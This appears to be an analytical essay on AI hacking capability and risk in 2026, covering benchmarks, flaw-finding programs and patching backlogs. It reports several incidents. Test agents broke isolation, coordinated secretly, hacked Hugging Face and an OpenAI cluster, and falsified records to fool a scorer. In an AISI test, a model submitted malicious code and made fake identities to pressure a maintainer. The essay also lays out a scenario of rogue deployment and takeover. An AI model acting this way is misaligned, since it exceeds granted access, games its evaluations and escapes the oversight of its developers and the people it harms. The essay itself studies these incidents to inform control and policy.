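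Results are less dramatic in tests on real products. The security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty may be a poor guide to which challenges models can solve.

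### How large the jump was

A pass-or-fail test can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps of an attack right. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it completes about 3 percent of its attacks. At 96 percent it completes 27 percent of them, and at 99 percent it completes 72 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, because real models can often retry a failed step, but the results on The Last Ones follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end, while Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and reached the end three times.

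So the underlying skill probably grew more smoothly than the table suggests, though still very quickly. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too. Completing the attack still matters most to the victim, because an intruder has done limited damage by step 22 but controls the network at step 32.

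None of this required wider adoption. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it, so the model could take over Zero Energy before it had any customers. The critics of Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a dangerous ability can appear between one model and the next while firms go on using AI much as before. Adoption does play an indirect part. AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, which paying customers want.

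Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that capability comes before use, however. They doubt that it leads to catastrophe, and the ranges can't settle that because they measure only the attacker's side. A company could run the same model against its own network for a few hundred dollars, find the route in and close it. Simulated networks can't show how many organisations will do this in time, or what criminals currently do with AI. In November 2026 the NCSC was still saying that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

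### Where biology and hacking differ

In hacking, a capability test comes close to measuring uplift. If a model can take over a network by itself, an unskilled person who obtains it without safeguards gains nearly all of its ability and has to supply only a target, some money and perhaps a first foothold. In biology a person still has to do the physical work, so a model's written test scores overstate what a beginner could achieve with it. Automated laboratories could narrow this difference by doing that work, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not hold once someone connects models to such tools.

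Hackers also lose much less when an attempt fails. They can start another the same day for a few hundred dollars or less, whereas a failed lab experiment can set someone back weeks and requires fresh supplies. Software can also be copied perfectly, unlike a person's skill at growing cells. On The Last Ones, the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones, and a full run with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, according to The Decoder.

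Experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, while AISI underestimated how quickly models would overcome Zero Energy. Two cases are too few to prove a bias, but they are a reason to be wary of drawing conclusions about biological weapons from hacking results, or the reverse.

Defences against biological and cyber attacks also differ. Relatively few companies sell the materials a biological attacker would need, so a government can try to make all of them screen their customers. Cyber defence depends on almost every organisation installing security fixes on its own network.

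Finally, a single success can be more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity, because a contagious virus spreads by itself, while taking over one company's network usually falls far short of a catastrophe. The biological trials are therefore reassuring only about how many people could succeed with mid-2025 models, and for a contagious disease, even a very small number could be too many.

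## What real attacks and restricted releases have shown

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders to notice intruders or repair flaws. Real networks usually have them, though some are slow to act. Since April 2026, outsiders have been able to follow how quickly defenders fix the flaws that AI finds and how much harm attackers do in the meantime.

### What Mythos Preview found and who got it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April with three examples of vulnerabilities the model had found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into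 an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model made nearly all of its discoveries without human guidance. Developers had fixed the flaws in all three examples before the announcement.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public for two main reasons. It thought no company, itself included, had safeguards good enough to stop customers from using such a model for serious attacks. It also expected rivals to build equally capable models soon, so it wanted the owners of important software to search their code for flaws first. It promised Project Glasswing's members up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a think tank's briefing for policymakers, criticised the choice of members because they were mostly large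 software companies and seemed not to include companies such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, which make the equipment that controls power grids and water plants.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are evidence against that denial. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder with Mythos. But IAPS notes that weaker models have sometimes beaten stronger ones when engineers built them into specialised tools. If a weaker model with good tools can find many of the same flaws, withholding Mythos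 kept less from attackers than the announcement implied.

The restriction lasted nine weeks in its original form. On 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on public sale, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Separate AI systems screen each request to Fable and send any that seem to concern hacking to an older model. Anthropic said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into a wider scheme, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

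### How quickly the flaws were repaired

Finding the flaws was much easier than fixing them. According to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by 22 May that they rated high or critical. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. For each report, they must check whether the flaw is real, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Fixing a serious flaw took them two weeks on average, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

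Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source projects. A message on the Openwall security mailing list (2026) preserved the May figures, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) has the November figures.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
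| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers repaired about 23, so the number awaiting repair tripled even though the share repaired doubled. Anthropic also had not yet reported tens of thousands of possible flaws, most of which no person had checked.

The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3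 percent of the same flaws that way. Garrity also found 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard listed 421, so the number of repairs is uncertain too.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on public sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. In both cases, a patch protects only the people who install it.

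### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 that looked worrying, but its maintainers left them alone because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 security researchers at Calif, working with AI, built working attacks. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker take over a web server. When the maintainers decided the bugs were harmless, they were in effect estimating how much expert labour an attack would need, and AI has reduced that amount. Developers of other software have presumably set aside old bugs for the same reason.

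The maintainers released patches on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attempts to use the flaws began on 17 October and that mass activity started soon after the patches came out. The security company Qualys counted 167 million copies of PHP on its customers' systems. *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026) reported that customers had updated about one in a thousand of those copies twelve hours after the news broke.

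The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's NCSC urged organisations to take offline any system they couldn't repair at once. Finland took government websites offline, and the Dutch parliament's site also went down. Smaller organisations were less likely to hear about the problem. Of the 5,610 stories Ward counted from CNN, Fox News, NPR and USA Today in the eight days after the disclosure, only nine mentioned PHP2Shell or the week's other major flaws.

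The mass break-ins did not happen. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A few days later the security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote that, as far as he could tell, none of the public attack code worked. Two research teams had working versions and kept them private. Sanabria wrote that "we lucked out" and that somebody would probably reproduce the teams' success.

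At least one group had more success than the amateurs. Corvin (2026) reported on 28 October, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. Two days later, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction.

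This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Ordinary institutions got through the week without new laws or emergency controls on AI, and shutting down a website for a day is a good example of resilience. But it also helped that the flaws happened to be very hard to exploit and that the first people to exploit them were honest, and no one can rely on either. As models improve, the difficulty of exploiting flaws is less likely to protect anyone next time. The group whose attack succeeded was skilled and apparently had a state behind it, which suggests that AI had not yet put this attack within reach of beginners.

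### How criminals and states use AI

IAPS describes two cases in which AI did much of an attacker's work. In 2025, hackers working for the Chinese state used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation. In early 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations, breaking into hundreds of servers and copying hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. Both attacks happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Mexican case is more worrying with regard to proliferation, because one person did what would normally take a team.

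Statistics on attacks are less alarming. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent. The rate for all newly published flaws was 1.4 percent, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier, partly because the number of published flaws has risen sharply. Attackers used 495 flaws for the first time in the first half of 2026, compared with 884 in all of 2025, so their pace rose by roughly 12 percent.

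The 1.3 percent is less reassuring than it seems, because it covers only flaws that researchers found with AI and reported. Nobody will label a flaw as an AI discovery if a criminal finds it with AI and keeps it secret. Attackers were also getting faster before Mythos appeared. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the number of serious, newly disclosed flaws used in confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that attackers used 29 percent of the flaws exploited in 2025 on or before the day of publication, up from about 24 percent. AI may explain part of this, but neither count shows how much.

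These figures fit well with the NCSC's view in November that attackers using AI were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. So far AI seems to have made familiar attacks cheaper and faster. This is roughly what one would expect early on, whichever side is right, because attackers have little reason to invent new methods while the old ones still work.

Better evidence will be hard to get. An AI company can monitor the models it hosts for misuse, which is how the public learned of the Chinese operation, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model that runs on the attacker's own computers. Slashdot's *More Cyberattacks. But Will They Force Us To Better Secure Our Systems?* (2026) quotes a late November CBS News report of a series of attacks on American federal agencies. Victims of such attacks may find out what an intruder took without ever learning whether AI planned the break-in.

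### How long before anyone can download the same ability

In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. IAPS estimates that Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, are about seven months behind American models, and it predicted that they would match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. The Decoder also reported a lag of about seven months for open-weight models on AISI's simulated company network. These estimates are close, so the two sides hardly disagree about how long the delay is.

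Opinions differ on how much the delay helps. If the estimate of seven months is right, attackers could expect a model comparable to Project Glasswing's by early November, just after Anthropic's latest count. By then, maintainers of open-source software had repaired about one in eight of the reported flaws. The count understates the benefit because it leaves out what Glasswing's members fixed in their own products, which have billions of users. But a head start of seven months was not enough for open-source software.

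A lag in months can also understate or overstate how well defenders are protected. On AISI's February trend, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long (2 to the power of 7/4.7). A defender with the best model therefore has a large advantage over an attacker with an open-weight one, but only if the defender uses it. Any model that can do the 20 hours of expert work needed to take over AISI's small simulated company can threaten a similar real company, however much better the best model is.

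A state with plenty of computing power doesn't have to wait seven months, because it can run a weaker model for longer. IAPS reports that using ten times as much computing power improved results in AISI's tests by up to 59 percent.

### Whether the history of bug-finding tools will repeat itself

Kapoor and Narayanan find the history of fuzzers reassuring. Criminals could always download these automated testing tools, but the tools mainly helped defenders. Much of the 2026 record follows this pattern. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, with fewer false alarms than it would expect from human testers. Firefox became safer, and one of Anthropic's partner banks used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. These organisations own the code or the accounts, employ experts and can act the same day, and the same advantages made fuzzers a defensive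 tool.

The pattern is weaker where the people who write a repair aren't the people who need it. Firefox updates itself, so one repair reaches nearly all its users. A hospital or a water company has to schedule each repair around equipment it can't easily switch off. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 industrial operators by the security company TXOne Networks, in which only 15 percent installed patches at least monthly. About half said they lacked staff or expertise, and nearly as many feared downtime.

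AI can also make it dangerous to publish a repair, which fuzzers never did. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Ward says that AI can now do this work, which once took an intelligence service or an elite hacking group. Linux's developers fixed a serious networking flaw on 5 October. On 27 October Anthropic said that Claude had written an attack that uses the flaw to seize control of some servers. On 2 November Ubuntu, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, still hadn't passed the repair on to its users.

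IAPS reports that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first known use by attackers fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These figures may overstate the fall. If the average covers flaws disclosed in each period, the recent figures include only flaws that attackers used quickly, because the slow cases haven't happened yet. An organisation is exposed from the day attackers can use a flaw until the day it installs the patch, so if the last two figures are accurate, the change hurts organisations that take more than about a day to patch.

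| The organisation installs patches after | Days exposed if attackers need 23 days | Days exposed if attackers need 1 day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 0 | 2 |
| 30 days | 7 | 29 |
| 90 days | 67 | 89 |

Faster attacks matter little to organisations that update almost at once. The slowest organisations were already exposed most of the time, so their exposure rises by only a third. An organisation that patches once a month, which much of industry considers diligent, is exposed for four times as long as before. The careful pace that makes normal institutions safe adopters of AI also weakens their defence against it, and on these numbers the reasonably careful ones are hurt most.

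Rushing to fix flaws can also cause disruption. Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email failed, aviation authorities grounded flights across the United States, several banks had trouble and the NSA's classified internal network went down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that every operator denied being hacked and that most blamed a faulty upgrade or repair. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress that the failures came from attempts to fix flaws that AI had found. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from a news report based on three anonymous sources, summarised by McAfee (2026) in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*. If it is true, AI's ability to find flaws led to the disruption of vital systems without any attacker using it, and the industrial operators who told TXOne that they feared downtime had good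 reason to.

### Eight months without a catastrophe

Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with AI. The worst known attacks led to stolen records and compromised networks, and the November failures ended within days.

However, eight months without a catastrophe since April are only weak evidence about how likely such a rare event is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 40 percent. The first estimate implies a 99 percent chance of getting through eight months without one, and the second implies a 71 percent chance. An observer who initially thought the two people equally likely to be right should now favour the first by only 58 to 42.

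The lack of widespread damage is better evidence against a narrower fear, that mass break-ins would follow within days if AI could exploit a flaw in software used everywhere. Attackers had that opportunity in October, made millions of attempts and mostly failed. But one episode can't show how often such attacks would fail, especially since these failed largely because the flaws were hard to exploit.

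It is also unclear how much restricting access has helped. Anthropic gave only vetted organisations access to Mythos without its cyber safeguards, so few criminals can have used a model of that class at full strength. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that the restriction was hardly needed, while their critics can argue that it worked. It will be easier to tell which explanation is right once an open-weight model of the same ability has been available for a while.

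## Incidents in laboratories and tests, before wide release

Human hackers chose the targets in the attacks on PHP servers and Mexican government offices. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems without being asked. Most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and they were taking a test at the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

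On 11 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each ExploitGym task names a program and one flaw in it, and the agent must use that flaw to extract a hidden piece of text. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

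OpenAI gave each agent an isolated virtual computer and access to an internal service for installing software. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days. OpenAI did not give them internet access or a way to communicate with one another, but the isolation failed and they got both.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where agents on other tasks could see it. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers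 to the public.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automatic scorer. Early accounts, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers. But within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have had full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

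About 700 agents took part. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined anyway to help the group. A few refused. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts on four services in all, and the cloud company Modal Labs said an OpenAI agent had got into its systems too, according to Fortune (2026). The agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI said its customers' data was safe.

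Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents had done. OpenAI's security alert came six days later, though there had been earlier warnings. In late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, and CyberScoop reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June but that OpenAI let the run continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July.

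Kapoor and Narayanan cite a Reuters report of 11 September that OpenAI agents under evaluation had attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face incident. RubyGems distributes code for the Ruby programming language, and the agents reportedly tried to upload malicious software to it. Programmers build code from such services into their own products, so a successful upload could have harmed many people who had never used an OpenAI model.

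The investigation had limits. OpenAI set its dates and agreed its scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and could not question the main model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. Their account of the main events is still fairly reliable, because OpenAI's own account agrees with it.

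### Tests with live internet access

On 28 July AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that AISI had set a hacking challenge with internet access switched on and the filters against cyber misuse switched off. Seven models made 122 attempts in total, and in ten of them an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

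In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. AISI said no harm resulted. Vetted organisations could already use Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol was public, but neither company sold its model in the form AISI tested (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

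Anthropic found four other incidents, all in tests that one outside partner had built. According to Anthropic, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude hacked three companies in these incidents, according to Constellation Research. The attacks are weak examples of misalignment because the testers' mistake explains much of Claude's behavior.

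That excuse doesn't apply to the AISI case. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the model attacked just as often (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm but attacked anyway. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The replays alone can't show whether Anthropic trained them to behave better or they became better at recognising tests.

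### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic insisted at the time that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release because of how a model behaves. But OpenAI made the decision after a public embarrassment, and no outsider had the power to make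 it.

Shelving a release doesn't by itself stop a company's staff from using the model. OpenAI has partly addressed this with an alignment evaluation, introduced for GPT-6 Astra, that it says can block a model before internal use. The reliability of this check depends on its tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the model's safety report, which Mowshowitz quoted that month, described more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

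### Kapoor and Narayanan's answer

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on these incidents, published on 14 September, takes a position between two opposing views. Many security professionals blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions and did not consider the agents' actions a new milestone. Many AI safety researchers saw an alignment crisis that they expected to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

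Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security professionals that OpenAI protected itself badly. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think companies can simply apply thirty-year-old security practices to AI agents, because agents will keep getting more capable and people will stay in control only if they invest enough in doing so. This is a noticeable change from their 2025 essay, in which they argued that keeping control required no technical breakthroughs.

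Kapoor and Narayanan also treat the incidents as mainly a security problem. They say safety researchers consider any rogue agent catastrophic because those researchers assume it could do harm in endless ways. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each. They put cyberattacks first because an agent can carry one out alone from start to finish, and they want similar investment in defences against biological weapons and the risks of military AI.

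They conclude from this that the next dollar would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They want research into controlling more capable agents, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes in how AI companies are run so that staff use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

OpenAI's findings support much of this. When its staff reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If the company's system for checking models' written reasoning for signs of trouble had been running on these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

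OpenAI already had an earlier version of this monitoring and used it on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to adopt such precautions out of self-interest, yet one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world had not fully done so. The slow adoption they had documented in hospitals and factories also affected safeguards at a company that particularly needed them. They now say they were overconfident on this point and paid too little attention to how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve at hacking.

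Kapoor and Narayanan also think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up well. According to this hypothesis, dangerous behaviour will show itself in small failures well before it can cause a disaster. As evidence, they argue that the agents did little serious harm, were bad at covering their tracks, and provoked a fierce public reaction. But the hypothesis is reassuring only if somebody acts on the small failures, and OpenAI missed or misunderstood several of them between late May and 19 July. The public reaction began after Hugging Face had been hacked.

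### The alignment researchers' answer

Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack, gave a more alarming interpretation in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months earlier, in the typical known case of an AI system cheating, one agent edited a test or opened a file it shouldn't have. In July more than a thousand agents cooperated for days on ambitious projects, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. Cotra felt that, compared with the earlier cases, this was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

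Cotra forecast that by about the end of February 2027 the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running on an AI company's computers without the company's knowledge. The agents might then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models as the company trained them. If the company meanwhile handed over more of its work to AI, the hidden group could gradually gain control of the company and of later AI development. Takeover in the ordinary sense would come later, only after governments and armed forces depended on the same systems.

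The July record supports the early part of this story better than the rest. The message board outlasted individual agents. The agent that started it passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others, so stopping one agent didn't stop the project. Agents also gained full control of part of OpenAI's research network. But they were not trying to survive or to recruit future models, and no one has yet seen agents take the later steps Cotra describes.

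Cotra disagrees most sharply with Kapoor and Narayanan about the agents' clumsiness. The agents went to great lengths to falsify the records of their work. About 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators read contained false entries, although all the false entries they noticed were small trials. The agents' reasoning shows that they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and it contains little about human investigators. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. If so, the traces they left reveal much more about their aims than about how well they could hide.

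There is also evidence that the problem began in training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. The training process rewarded some of this behavior. Better security controls would not have removed that tendency, which is why researchers told Axios that such controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

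Kapoor and Narayanan have the stronger argument about the July attack, because OpenAI's own tests suggest that precautions it already had would have stopped it. The case for putting control ahead of alignment in future is weaker. The monitoring that would have worked in July reads what models write down, so it would be much less useful against a model that reasons without writing. As Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued, a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

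### Whether a test counts as deployment

If deployment means only release to customers, the Hugging Face attack contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arrive with deployment, because the main model was never going to be released to customers.

If deployment also covers a company's own use of its models, the answer depends on what counts as use. OpenAI's staff ran the ExploitGym agents to find out what the model could do, not to get work done. Training is even less like use, yet agents in training runs were leaving one another notes by 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. People can finish writing an ordinary program before they decide what to connect it to, but an AI agent learns to use a computer by using one, so its developer must give it some access during development.

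It is more useful to ask what access people gave each system and what the system did with it than to ask whether the system was deployed. Defining deployment as running a model with tools would cover every incident, but it would also cover nearly all training of modern agents, so it wouldn't separate deployment from development.

| Incident | What people gave the agents | What the agents did without permission |
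| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI training and tests, May to early July | Isolated computers and an internal software service | Communicated with one another, reached the internet and took control of the software service |
| ExploitGym, July | The same, rebuilt after the outage | Reached the internet again, broke into Hugging Face and took over an OpenAI research cluster |
| Anthropic's outside tests | The real internet, by mistake | Attacked real targets after testers had told Claude there was no internet access |
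| AISI's test, July | The real internet, on purpose | Submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake identities |

People gave each of these systems a computer to act on, which is consistent with part of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument. But the agents at OpenAI started with a little access and took much more, which contradicts the argument's assumption that AI would have only the power people chose to give it. A less skilled model would have been limited to the access it started with.

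The incidents also show that a model can pose more risk before release than after it. GPT-5.6 Sol had safeguards when it reached customers, but it joined the attack on Hugging Face during a test in which those safeguards were off. Developers switch them off to measure what a model can do, so a dangerous model has the fewest restraints before release. Internal testing is therefore better treated as a separate stage with its own risk. OpenAI now takes roughly this view, stating that the danger of unauthorised, misaligned action applies to internal development as well as external deployment.

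The attack did not depend on AI's spread through society. If hospitals and banks had banned AI altogether in June, the agents would still have reached Hugging Face in July. People also had little time to step in, because less than three days passed between the first message on the rebuilt board and the first code that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers. The argument that society has decades to adjust is not reassuring about an event this fast, and only people at one company could have stopped it at the source.

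### What the limited damage proves

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed them at Level 2 on its five-level scale of loss of control, which starts at Level 0, normal operation. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 2 as isolated incidents in real-world systems, or several research findings that point the same way.

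Hugging Face expelled the agents without knowing what they were, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences built against human attackers also work against a misaligned AI. Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so a victim with access to AI can use it to fight back. However, Hugging Face is a technology company with good engineers, and a small hospital might not have noticed the agents.

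Luck also helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack, so the shutdown was not a deliberate defence. By the time Hugging Face acted the next day, activity had already fallen sharply.

The agents' aims also limited the harm. They were trying to get a good score, and once inside Hugging Face they mostly looked for information about a scorer. When they didn't find it, some of the leading agents gave up. The agents had no reason to destroy data or demand money. A criminal or hostile state directing equally skilled agents would have had one, and OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The modest damage is therefore poor evidence of how much harm the same skills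 could do if directed toward other aims.

Nobody knows how complete the record is, either. No existing policy would have required OpenAI or Hugging Face to report the attack, even to a government (Fortune, 2026). METR had already documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The public learned about the July attack because the two companies chose to disclose it, which they could do only because the agents had left plenty of evidence. If later agents hid from people as carefully as these tried to hide from a scorer, there would also be little visible damage for a while.

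## The case for national rules on how AI is used

No law required OpenAI to tell any government about the attack on Hugging Face. Among many other measures, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require reports of harmful AI incidents. They expect each country to do most of the work itself. Whether national rules are enough depends on who is harmed when a country gets its rules wrong.

### Why a country would regulate by itself

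Governments often fear that strict rules will drive an industry abroad. If they all relax their rules to prevent this, every country ends up less safe. In their 2025 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often race to the bottom in a similar way. American meatpackers, mine owners, steamboat operators and clothing manufacturers once competed by neglecting safety. They could do this because workers and customers were the ones harmed, and few customers could judge how safe a factory or boat was. Such races end when regulators hold companies responsible for unsafe practices, for example through inspections or liability for injuries.

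Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect the same race between countries, because a country can't easily pass the harm on to others. If its hospitals adopt a faulty diagnostic tool, its own patients suffer. The two therefore compare AI in ordinary use to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. States raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race to build power stations. Nuclear accidents threatened people living nearby, and the backlash crippled the industry in many countries.

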